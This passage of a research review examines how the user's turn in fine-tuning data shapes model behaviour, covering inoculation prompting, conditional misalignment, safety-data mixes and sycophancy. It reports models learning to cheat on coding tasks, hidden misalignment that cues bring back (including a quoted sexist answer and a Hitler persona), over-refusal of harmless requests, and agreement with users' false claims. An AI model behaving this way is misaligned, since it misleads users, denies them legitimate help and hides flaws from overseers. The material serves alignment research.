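Suppose the training replies score 80 out of 100 for rudeness, the untrained model scores 10, and k is 1. Without an added sentence, Tₛ equals T₀ and the model ends at 80. If an added sentence raises the untrained model's score to 75, only 5 points are left to learn, so training moves the model from 10 to 15. If the sentence raises the score to 90, the model is 10 points ruder than the training replies, so training lowers its score from 10 to 0.

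In a toy experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, using eight traits and four combinations of data and added request, estimates of k were consistently close to 1, and somewhat lower for large changes. A developer can also use the formula to choose a sentence, by measuring Tₛ before any training. In the main experiments, sentences that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better after it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This method failed for a Qwen model that had no instruction training and ignored the requests.

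A request for one trait often elicits others. In an experiment meant to teach a model empathy without playfulness, asking for playful replies during training suppressed both traits, because playful replies tend to be warm. Separating playfulness from brevity worked much better.

This account differs from the one that first motivated the work. In the comments on *Inoculation prompting*, a forum post about the project, someone who had worked on it recalled the original theory that changing the instructions would let the model be rewarded for obedience. The commenter now thinks that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, and that training therefore does not strengthen a cheating persona.

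*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives some support to that change of mind. It used synthetic documents to teach a model that cheating for reward is compatible with being well aligned. The model professed this belief even in debate and under adversarial questioning, but the belief did not inoculate it. Prompts that presented cheating as acceptable did protect models, which scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. A general belief that cheating is permitted apparently doesn't protect a model the way a request in the prompt does.

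Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on malicious advice, with or without a request for evil answers at the start of the first user message. When trained without the request, the model later gave answers that scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil. When trained with a request drawn at random from a set of three, its answers scored 31.6. Random sentences and neutral instructions barely lowered the score, which stayed at 97% and 95% of its level without the request.

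The researchers also measured the gradient, which indicates how training would change the model's internal activity to reduce the loss. They compared it with a direction associated with evil answers. The resulting cosine is positive when training pushes towards evil and negative when it pushes away:

| Added to the user's first message | Average loss per reply token | Push along the "evil" direction |
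|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.703 | 0.0122 |
| A neutral instruction | 3.831 | 0.0145 |
| A request for evil answers | 3.358 | 0.0023 |

The request made the malicious replies easier to predict and removed most of the gradient's push towards evil. This fits the idea that the request accounts for the replies, but the push cannot be the whole mechanism. Inoculation worked just as well when the researchers deleted that part of the gradient throughout training, and deleting it without inoculation made the model barely less evil. Their training loss also included the user's words, though they report that their main conclusions hold when it includes only the replies.

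Preventative steering, tested for comparison, adds the evil direction to the model's activity during training and removes it afterwards. This reversed the push, bringing it to −0.0214. In a model that had already learned evil, preventative steering reduced the trait by 61 points relative to undefended training, while the rotating requests reduced it by less than one point. A request in the user's turn seems better at preventing a bad trait than at removing one.

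### Use in reinforcement learning

Tan, Wichers, Grant and their colleagues trained models to imitate supplied replies in all their experiments. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied inoculation to reinforcement learning. Their models had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a prompt that made cheating acceptable reduced this broader misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic began using the technique to train Claude.

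The timing of the prompt seems to matter. MacDiarmid and colleagues kept it in place both when the model wrote its replies and when it learned from them. They also tried adding a permission to cheat to finished transcripts and training a model to imitate them, but that model was still misaligned, especially on agentic tasks. Because the replies can't be held fixed in reinforcement learning, these results don't isolate the prompt's effect as well as the classroom control does.

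Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general permission to cheat worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but imitation training needed requests for a specific kind of cheating. Specific requests are less useful in practice because a developer has to know in advance how the model will cheat. One possible reason for the difference is that in reinforcement learning the same model writes its replies under the same permission, so they already fit it, while a cheating solution from another source may need a more specific request to explain it.

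### Clean models that misbehave on cue

The main qualification to these findings comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who tested models on prompts that resembled the training prompts. They took GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom requests for insecure code and added to each standard question a claim that the user was preparing materials for a class and had a legitimate purpose. Misaligned answers rose from nearly zero to 7.1%, averaged over seven training runs. One such answer, to a question about gender roles, was that women belong in the kitchen.

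The wrapper contained no harmful request and even included a statement that the answer would have no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapper, so the wording alone doesn't explain the result. The wrapper affected GPT-4o much less, at 0.3%. Tan and colleagues had found a similar effect when they moved the cue to the system prompt, where "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" produced occasional misalignment in models trained on the classroom data and none in the original model.

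Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and it also appears when developers dilute bad data with good. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful dialogues in various proportions. As a trigger, they used a system prompt that told the model to put its answer into a Python template like those in the training tasks:

| Training data | Model | Misaligned, no coding prompt | Misaligned, with coding prompt |
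|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A model trained on a mix that was 90% insecure code would therefore pass a standard test. The added good dialogues had mostly taught the model in which contexts not to misbehave. These experiments changed the replies in the mix as well as the requests, so they don't isolate the effect of the requests. They do show that the form of a request can determine which of two very different behaviours a model produces.

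The subject of the request can also work as a cue. In another dataset, 20% of the training dialogues were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this dataset gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip.

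Later training on good examples helps, but perhaps less than it first appears. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that 200 good examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code on their tests. Dubiński and colleagues found that after training on 10,000 examples of helpful chat, a model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. That rate is small, but it could still mean many misaligned answers because a deployed assistant handles a great many coding requests.

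Inoculated models are also conditionally misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculating system prompt that called it a "malicious, evil assistant", then tested it with one that called it a "maximally truth-seeking AI". This harmless description brought back substantial misalignment, but had no such effect on the original model or one trained on secure code.

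In an odder case, researchers trained models on a few dozen questions that shared an unusual format and had answers matching Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner. Without inoculation, models tested in that format gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Most of the resulting models almost never gave that name under ordinary conditions, but they did so nearly 100% of the time when the instruction was restored. Even telling them never to adopt unexpected characters often made them give the name again. With a different inoculating sentence, only wording very close to that sentence triggered the behavior, so the problem depends heavily on which sentence is used.

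The effect was smaller when some models learned from their own replies. A system prompt told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly but treat everything else truthfully and helpfully. The researchers trained one copy on GPT-4.1's own wrong answers and another on wrong answers from Qwen3-32B, then restored the prompt and asked the usual questions, which are not trivia. The copy trained on GPT-4.1's answers was misaligned 11.6% of the time, and the copy trained on Qwen3-32B's answers 21.6%. The first copy showed no misalignment under prompts that merely resembled the original or reversed it. Learning from its own replies also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably, but did not help Qwen3-32B.

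Including the model's reasoning in the training data also reduced conditional misalignment, from 18.4% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1. The reasoning often included a statement that the user wanted a wrong answer, so it may have acted as a longer version of the inoculating prompt. However, training on replies with only the empty reasoning markers left also lowered the rate, to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself may account for only part of the improvement.

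These two findings may help explain why inoculation did well at Anthropic, where the models learned from their own replies and reasoned throughout. Dubiński and colleagues add that cheating on a test is less closely associated with evil than insecure code or a Nazi persona is, so there may be less to suppress. They did not test full reinforcement learning, and the 75 to 90% reduction was measured without the inoculating prompt, so it is uncertain how Anthropic's models would behave with the prompt restored.

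### Choosing which examples to inoculate

If the same phrase accompanies every training example, no example shows good behaviour without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *Don't Inoculate Everything* with a small set of clean examples, which show the desired behaviour without the bad one. They give these examples varied, ordinary system prompts and keep the inoculating prompt for the rest. In their main experiments, clean examples were 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them enough to make up a quarter of the training.

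In all six set-ups, the bad behaviour appeared less often under unrelated prompts than it did with standard inoculation. The models also kept more of the desired behaviour on average. Emergent misalignment was also lower in the three set-ups that taught harmful advice on sport, money or medicine.

In one of their comparisons, the researchers trained two versions of the model on the same replies with the same repetition, changing only the prompts attached to the clean examples. Varied ordinary prompts still gave better results than the inoculating prompt. The benefit therefore came partly from showing the model good behaviour in many contexts, which is a more plausible goal for a training set than explaining every bad reply. However, the researchers changed system prompts, and nobody has shown that varying the users would work equally well.

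Sorting bad examples into the clean set by mistake raised unwanted behaviour substantially. Inoculating a few clean examples did little harm, so inoculation is the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example.

Other methods avoid ordinary words that might turn up in real conversations. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the added sentence with extra weights that developers remove before release, so there is no phrase for a user to repeat. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token and trained a model on documents describing it as the mark of a special setting where AIs may behave unsafely. They then put the token in the system prompt while training the model on risky advice. Without the token at test time, misalignment on questions unlike those in training was 17%, compared with 41% for models without this preparation.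 The method did not beat ordinary inoculation, and similar prompts could still bring the bad behaviour back.

### A different character, or the same one under different conditions

In these experiments, changing the request may keep the assistant from acquiring a bad character, or the assistant may acquire it anyway and show it only when a prompt resembles the training data. The standard tests can't distinguish between these possibilities because they contain nothing that would trigger the bad behaviour.

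The meaning of the added text matters, which suggests that the text changes what the model learns. If it were only a marker for when to misbehave, any fixed text should work, but placebos failed in Tan and colleagues' experiments and neutral sentences failed in Grant and colleagues'. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, the same system prompt did not help a model that had not learned what the special setting meant. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also reports that requests for the bad trait worked better than placebos. The requests reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and some of the protection remained even when the inoculating prompt was present at test time, although a pure marker would give no protection in that case.

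There is also evidence that training can change something like a character. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they associate with a toxic persona. The pattern was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in models that had learned to misbehave. Reasoning models trained to give bad answers sometimes called themselves a "bad boy". These experiments didn't vary the user's request, so they don't show whether a different request would prevent such a character from emerging.

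Riché and Warncke, by contrast, found that arbitrary prompts can suppress desirable traits as well as bad ones. Rephrasing the inoculating prompt between examples sometimes restored the good traits, but often allowed more of the bad ones. They could not determine how much of the effect is mere conditioning, which seems to depend strongly on the set-up.

Grant and colleagues report a result that supports the same conclusion. On data that taught sycophancy, single fixed requests reduced the later sycophancy score from 94.1 to an average of 5.6, but rotating among three requests reduced it only to 41.1. If only the meaning of the request mattered, rotation should have weakened the effect much less. Changing the system prompt at test time also removed most of the evil that remained in their inoculated models, which suggests that some of it depended on the training context.

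Conditional misalignment is the strongest evidence that a bad character can survive. The misbehaviour that returns is as varied as the original and appears on subjects far from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning shifts the model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts. Inoculation, dilution and later training on good examples reduce the general shift but don't necessarily erase the context-specific tendencies.

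That seems right, but the user's request can also reduce the misalignment that a trigger can bring out. GPT-4o trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 65% of the time when test prompts evoked coding. After training on the same code with the classroom requests, it gave them only 0.4% of the time in a coding template. The two figures come from different experiments, but the gap seems much too large to reflect the same character responding to a different cue. GPT-4.1 kept more of the bad behaviour, at 7.1% under the classroom wrapper. The same change to the user's turns can therefore remove nearly all the misalignment these tests detect in one model and hide some of it in another.

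## Experiments on the mix of harmful and harmless requests

A developer who wants an assistant to refuse harmful requests has to decide how many of them to include in training, and which harmless requests to include with them. This mix helps determine which requests the model will refuse. Changing the mix almost always changes the training replies too, whereas the replies stayed the same when the requests for insecure code were given a classroom setting.

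### Red-team data and the first safety mixes

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two datasets collected separately for some of Anthropic's first assistants. For one, crowdworkers asked for help with writing, questions or plans, and chose the more helpful of two replies at each step. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. Reward models fitted to one dataset did much worse than chance on the other. Fitting them to both mostly fixed this, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions in which the datasets were mixed.

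Helpful conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-team conversations got worse, because each continued from the reply the worker had chosen. Bai and colleagues thought the red-team approach was a good way to explore bad behaviour but probably a poor way to teach good behaviour, and suspected it caused subtle problems in reinforcement learning.

Assistants trained on both datasets were much less harmful than those trained on helpfulness alone, a comparison that *Constitutional AI* (2022) also draws on. Ganguli and colleagues found that, of the model types they tested, only those trained this way became harder to attack as they grew. However, Bai and colleagues warned that too much emphasis on avoiding harm leads to safe replies that don't address what the person needs, like the evasive ones Ganguli and colleagues saw. The two datasets differed in their requests, replies and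 instructions to raters, so these results can't isolate the effect of the requests.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used the red-team corpus for supervised fine-tuning. They drew 2,000 questions from it, rephrased them as instructions and had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, most of which were refusals. They added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary Alpaca items and trained three models. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the models much safer without making them noticeably less capable or helpful.

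When more harmful requests were added, the models began to over-refuse, for example when asked how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues measured this with 50 harmless but alarmingly worded questions from XSTest. Each added harmful request came with a safe reply, so the experiment shows the effect of adding both.

*DataRx* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from mixing safety data into training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Models that gave fewer harmful replies generally refused more harmless requests. With one safety dataset, a few examples greatly reduced harmful replies, but larger amounts sometimes increased them again, perhaps because the model had learned only the kinds of risk in the sample.

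### The same refusals beside different harmless requests

The number of refusals in a training set does not by itself determine how often the model will refuse harmless requests. Suppose a set contains 100 requests for help with opening a lock to steal something, all refused, and 100 harmless requests, all answered. The model looks at only two cues, whether a request mentions a lock and whether it mentions theft. It refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where

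s = b + w₁ · lock + w₂ · theft

Each cue counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and training sets the three numbers b, w₁ and w₂. Training continues until the model refuses harmful requests 99% of the time and harmless ones 1% of the time, which requires s to be about 4.6 for harmful requests and −4.6 for harmless ones.

Locks and theft always appear together if all 100 harmless requests are for recipes, so training raises both weights equally, ending with b = −4.6 and both weights at 4.6. For a tenant who asks how to open their own jammed lock, s = −4.6 + 4.6 = 0, and the model refuses half the time. Replacing 50 of the recipe requests with harmless questions about locks leaves only one solution, b = −4.6, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 9.2, and the model then refuses the tenant 1% of the time.

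| New request | Refusal rate after 100 recipes | Refusal rate after 50 recipes and 50 lock questions |
|---|---|---|
| Theft involving a lock | 99% | 99% |
| Harmless question about a lock | 50% | 1% |
| Theft without a lock | 50% | 99% |
| Recipe | 1% | 1% |

Both models learned from the same 100 refusals. The first had enough capacity to distinguish theft from a jammed lock, but its training data didn't show which cue mattered. Even a few lock questions would have taught it the difference if training had continued until the model fitted them. The models' training data differed in answers as well as questions, but this simple kind of model learns only whether to refuse.

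Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, made a similar comparison with real models. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then trained models on the same harmful requests and refusals, together with either 248 of these matched harmless requests or about 22,000 Alpaca items. One of the models was a version of Llama 3 that others had altered so that it rarely refused:

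| Test | Before training | With 22,000 Alpaca items | With 248 matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 85% | 0% | 2% |

The matched requests worked much better despite being far fewer, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench. The Alpaca result is oddly extreme, since Bianchi and colleagues also combined refusals with Alpaca items and their models remained about as helpful as before. The size of the effect may depend on how heavily training weights the refusals. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, which would count a reply that apologises and then helps as a refusal.

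A second comparison avoids the large difference in quantity. Xue and colleagues rewrote the matched requests to make them less like the harmful ones, first slightly and then more freely. They had to change the answers to those requests too, but the refusals in the training data stayed the same. Refusals of ordinary user questions rose from 21% to 55% and then to 60%, while the share of harmful requests answered fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and then rose to 4.2%.

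The pattern also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own replies. The model refused 67% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests after training with Alpaca and 18% after training with the matched requests. The wording of the supplied answers is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect.

### Four kinds of request in WildJailbreak

The most detailed study of how to compose such a mix is *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Leading developers keep their own safety data private, so the researchers built a public dataset called WildJailbreak. Its requests are either plain or adversarial, which means that they wrap what they ask for in the kind of elaborate framing people use to get around refusals. Both types can be harmful or harmless:

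| Kind of request | Number | How the researchers made the requests | Where the replies came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote direct requests in 13 categories of risk | GPT-3.5 wrote detailed refusals |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote requests with alarming words or sensitive subjects but no harmful aim | GPT-3.5 answered them |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | Models rewrote the plain harmful requests | Refusals written for the plain versions |
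| Adversarial harmless | 78,706 | Models rewrote the plain harmless requests | GPT-3.5 answered them |

The framing came from real conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users had not been told to attack a model. The framing in earlier public safety datasets, including the one by Bianchi and colleagues, was much less varied.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples from which they had removed refusals, and added up to 50,000 examples of each kind from WildJailbreak. They did not drop one kind at a time, but compared the full mix with several partial ones:

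| Added to the general data | Plain harmful requests answered | Adversarial harmful requests answered | Plain harmless requests refused | Adversarial harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful kinds | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Both plain kinds | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
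| Both adversarial kinds | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

When elaborate framing appeared only in harmful training requests, the model refused 54.4% of harmless requests framed the same way. Adding harmless requests to the two harmful kinds in the training data reduced that figure to 1.6%, while the share of adversarial harmful requests the model answered rose only from 0.2% to 1.7%. The change also added 100,000 helpful replies and doubled the amount of WildJailbreak data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the harmless requests.

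Over-refusal of plain requests hardly changed, ranging from 6.4% to 10.4%. The general data may already have taught the model that plain requests usually deserve an answer. The paper concludes that training on harmful requests alone leads to exaggerated caution, but its results strongly support this only for adversarial requests.

Comparing the mix whose harmful requests were all plain with the mix whose harmful requests were all adversarial comes closest to changing only the user turn, because the adversarial requests reuse refusals written for the plain ones. The model trained on plain harmful requests answered 58.2% of the adversarial harmful requests and refused only 2.0% of their harmless counterparts. The model trained on adversarial harmful requests answered 1.0% and refused 54.8%. The researchers sampled the two sets separately, so the refusals weren't identical, but the large difference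 suggests that the form of the harmful requests in training largely determined which later requests the model refused.

Harmless requests also had some effect on how the model treated harmful ones, but the effect depended on which harmful requests the test contained. When plain harmless requests were added to the plain harmful ones, the share of plain harmful requests the model answered fell from 5.0% to 1.9%, as the lock example would predict. But the model also became less likely to correctly refuse the harmful questions in XSTest, with correct refusals falling from 90.5% to 83.5%.

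Training on as few as 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made the model much safer, but raising satisfactory responses above 95% took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples. Bianchi and colleagues needed only a few hundred safety examples, but they did not test elaborate adversarial requests.

### Harmless requests near the line

A developer might hope to keep the refusals and add just enough harmless requests to prevent over-refusal. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) tested this with the same harmful requests and replies in both conditions. Its design was inspired by methods that train a model to answer altered prompts consistently.

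They generated 64 replies to each of 5,000 adversarial harmful requests, using the model they were about to train. They kept the requests that sometimes produced a harmful reply and sometimes a safe one, and used one of the model's own safe replies as the target. They then trained on the hardest half of these requests, either alone or alternating with an equal number of adversarial harmless requests. Llama 3 8B gave these results:

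| Training | Adversarial harmful requests answered | Adversarial harmless requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Harmful requests only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Harmful and harmless requests | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Including harmless requests in training prevented much of the over-refusal, but it was still more than twice as high as before training. The model had written the replies to these requests itself, so it had little new to learn from them about how to answer. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, showed the same pattern. It refused 90.0% of the adversarial harmless requests when trained without the harmless examples and 66.2% when trained with them.

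Harder harmful requests also made the 8B model more cautious, even though the number of harmful and harmless requests stayed the same. When Gupta and colleagues used a random half of the harmful requests in the mixed training instead of the hardest half, the model refused only 30.0% of adversarial harmless requests, but it answered 7.9% of the harmful ones.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to refuse requests for political propaganda or manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. One test pair consists of a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy and a request for a text that condemns its enforcement of the policy as malicious. The researchers acknowledge that developers make a choice about values when they decide whether a model should refuse the second request.

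Training on political refusals alone made the model refuse most of the targeted requests, but also many harmless ones. In one version, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate rose from 9.5% to 84.8% on the targeted political requests and from 2% to 74% on the harmless XSTest questions, most of which had nothing to do with politics.

The researchers then added 5,000 harmless political requests, each written as the counterpart of a harmful one, to a mix of about 40,000 political refusals and 5,000 general harmless examples. They tested the resulting models on 1,539 new pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Over-refusal fell by 48.3 percentage points to 4.6% in Qwen3-8B, and by 53.3 points to 28.7% in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Correct refusals of the harmful requests fell by only 2.9 and 4.4 points, respectively.

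The original model wrote the replies to the new requests. Training penalised the model for departing from the original model's probabilities for each token, rather than rewarding it for imitating the replies in the usual way. The examples therefore mainly taught the model when to keep its earlier behaviour. This is close to a test of new user turns alone, although the larger dataset also meant more training steps.

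The improvement did not extend to the harmless XSTest questions. In the same comparison, Qwen3-8B refused 13.2% of them both with and without the paired requests, while the second model's refusal rate rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%. If the added requests had made the assistant more trusting in general, these rates should have fallen, so the improvement looks more like better coverage of one subject than a change in character.

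### How much the refusals themselves matter

The reverse experiment keeps the requests and changes the replies. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on 1,024 Alpaca items and 256 harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. The refusals usually opened with a stock statement such as an apology, followed by a reason. Kim and Kim moved that statement, removed it or made the reason more specific, then counted how many harmless XSTest questions the models answered properly:

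| Form of the refusals in training | Answered by Llama-3.1-8B | Answered by Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reason | 39% | 49% |
| Reason, then stock statement | 60% | 60% |
| Reason only | 71% | 75% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 83% |

On two tests of harmful requests, the models trained on the first kind of refusal complied at most 2% of the time, and those trained on the last kind at most 8%. Changing only the replies reduced over-refusal about as much as adding harmless requests did in some of the other experiments, and both changes made the models slightly less safe.

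Kim and Kim argue that a stock statement teaches a model to rely on superficial cues. The same words follow every harmful request, so the model can learn to produce them whenever it sees an alarming word. A reason that names counterfeiting or burglary depends on what the user asked. The amount of safety data at which over-refusal begins therefore depends on how the refusals are written as well as on the mix. Bianchi and colleagues' figure of a few hundred examples applies to refusals written in a particular style.

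López-Ávila and colleagues found that the replies also affect over-refusal. They kept almost exactly the same general harmless requests but replaced replies from an outside source with the model's own, after checking that these answered the request. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. The users' questions can't explain the improvement, since they barely changed, but the checking may explain part of it.

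### Training data with no harmful requests

Many companies fine-tune an existing assistant on ordinary examples from their own field. This can make the model less willing to refuse harmful requests, even when the data contains none. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. Most of their runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

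They trained seven chat models on 1,600 examples from each of five harmless datasets, three times per dataset with different random seeds. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests a model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Alpaca and Dolly, both sets of general instructions, weakened refusal in 21 and 18 of their 21 runs, respectively. Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, did so in 15 of 21. The median rise was 22 points for both Alpaca and Dolly and 15 points for Code-Alpaca.

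Task-style datasets, which ask for the same kind of answer every time, mostly had little effect on refusal. GSM8K weakened refusal in only one of the seven models, OLMo-2-13B, where harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, did not weaken refusal in any model. Training all the weights weakened refusal more than using adapters. After training all the weights on the three instruction datasets, two models answered between 41% and 84% of harmful requests.

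Training only on harmless requests might teach a model that users never mean harm, but this is not enough to explain the loss of refusals. GSM8K and MedQA also contain no harmful requests, and most models trained on those datasets kept refusing harmful ones.

The models also still recognised harmful requests. Cao and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to the original models' internal activity, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned models, including some versions of an eighth model. At the last token of the request, the classifiers still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. At the last token before the reply, the activity for harmful requests had moved towards that for harmless ones. Models whose refusal had weakened kept a median of 38% of the original separation at that point, compared with 87%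 for the other models. This suggests that fine-tuning changed something closer to the decision to refuse, though the measurements can't show that the shift caused the weaker refusal.

Alpaca and GSM8K differ in both their requests and their replies. Many Alpaca requests are short instructions to explain or list something, as are many harmful test requests, and the replies start helping at once. A habit learned from Alpaca might carry over to a request for instructions on robbing a bank more easily than a habit of working through sums learned from GSM8K. Cao and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether the form of the request or the reply matters more.

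Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, separated the effect of the questions from that of the answers. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on harmless questions from Alpaca and Dolly, paired with either the original answers or answers the model had written itself. Training on the model's own answers reduced safety much less, and with Dolly's questions it made the model slightly safer after one pass through the data. More training eventually caused a small loss of safety. Since the questions were the same, most of the damage in this experiment came from the unfamiliar answers.

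Gupta and colleagues' control runs, which trained models on plain harmless requests with the models' own replies, gave a similar but less clear result. The 8B model answered 12.8% of adversarial harmful requests after training, up from 11.5%. On ClearHarm, a set of openly harmful requests, the figure rose from 1.1% to 6.8%, so harmless training can weaken refusal somewhat even when a model trains on its own replies. None of these studies made the opposite comparison by pairing the same answers with different harmless questions.

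The evidence on task-style data is less consistent. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that adapter training on GSM8K made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B substantially less safe, but the same version of Llama kept refusing harmful requests in Cao and colleagues' runs. The experiments used different training and testing procedures, which can greatly affect the results. Fraser and colleagues found that two models trained on the same data for the same time, but with different random seeds, complied with 73% and 82% of harmful requests.

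Errors by the judge can also make a model look less safe than it is. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter. An automatic judge rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Across the datasets they tried, safety generally got worse in the first two passes through the data and then recovered. Only the smallest of their four models ended up more harmful on average. The loss of refusal that Cao and colleagues saw after training on Alpaca is more convincing than most single results because it appeared in all seven models with every seed, and a second judge supported the same conclusions. But they trained on only 1,600 examples, so their results don't show whether refusal would recover with longer training.

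## Experiments with users who push, disagree or insult

Users can put pressure on the assistant even when the question is harmless, by stating their own answer first or rejecting the assistant's. This pressure suits experiments on user turns because researchers can add it without changing the correct reply, as when a user claims that two plus two is five.

### Opinions unrelated to the truth

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an early study from Google DeepMind, examined the PaLM models and Flan-PaLM, the versions trained to follow instructions. Instruction training made the smallest model repeat a user's opinion 26% more often on subjects such as politics and philosophy. The researchers suggest that the training data may not have distinguished users' opinions from their instructions. Flan-PaLM models also tended to agree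 that 1 + 1 = 956446 when a user who claimed to be a professor of mathematics agreed with it. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest model rejected such sums almost every time.

To break models' habit of agreeing with users, Wei and colleagues turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each training prompt, a fictional professor agreed or disagreed with the claim, regardless of whether it was true. The target reply gave the correct answer either way.

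How often users are right determines what a model can learn from such data. If users are right about 90% of claims, a model that always agrees with them matches 90% of the replies without judging any of the claims. In the arithmetic data that Wichers and colleagues used to test inoculation, the users were always right, so agreement matched every reply. If a coin flip decides each user's opinion, agreement matches only half the replies, and the model has to judge the claims to do better.

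The training works only if the model can judge the claims. If a model does not know whether a claim is true, the training replies seem to side with the user at random, and the model may learn to answer at random too. The researchers therefore removed every claim that a model got wrong when no opinion was present. A model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically on the false sums after training without this filter, but was almost always right when the filter was used.

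After this training, models of every size repeated users' opinions less often on questions with no correct answer, by between 4.7% and 10.0%. The larger models also rejected false sums almost every time, even when the user endorsed them, although the training data contained no mathematics. These models already rejected the sums when nobody endorsed them, so practice at judging claims can't explain much of the improvement. But the smallest model began agreeing with all the false sums, perhaps because it had passed the filter by guessing.

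### Training for the same answer with and without pressure

Wei and colleagues needed to know which claims were true. Consistency training avoids this by using the model's own answer to a neutral question as the target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested it on Google's Gemma and Gemini models. It has four steps:

1. Take a neutral question, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A): 5, (B): 4".
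2. Record the current model's reply. Suppose it chooses B.
3. Add pressure to the question: "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
4. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded reply to the question with the pressure added.

Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.98 after the neutral question but only 0.4 after the user says they prefer A. The loss on B is then 0.02 in the neutral case and 0.92 under pressure. Training on the neutral question would change very little because the model already gives that reply, so nearly everything it learns in step 4 comes from the sentence added to the user's turn. This is strong evidence that user turns can matter even when the replies contain nothing new.

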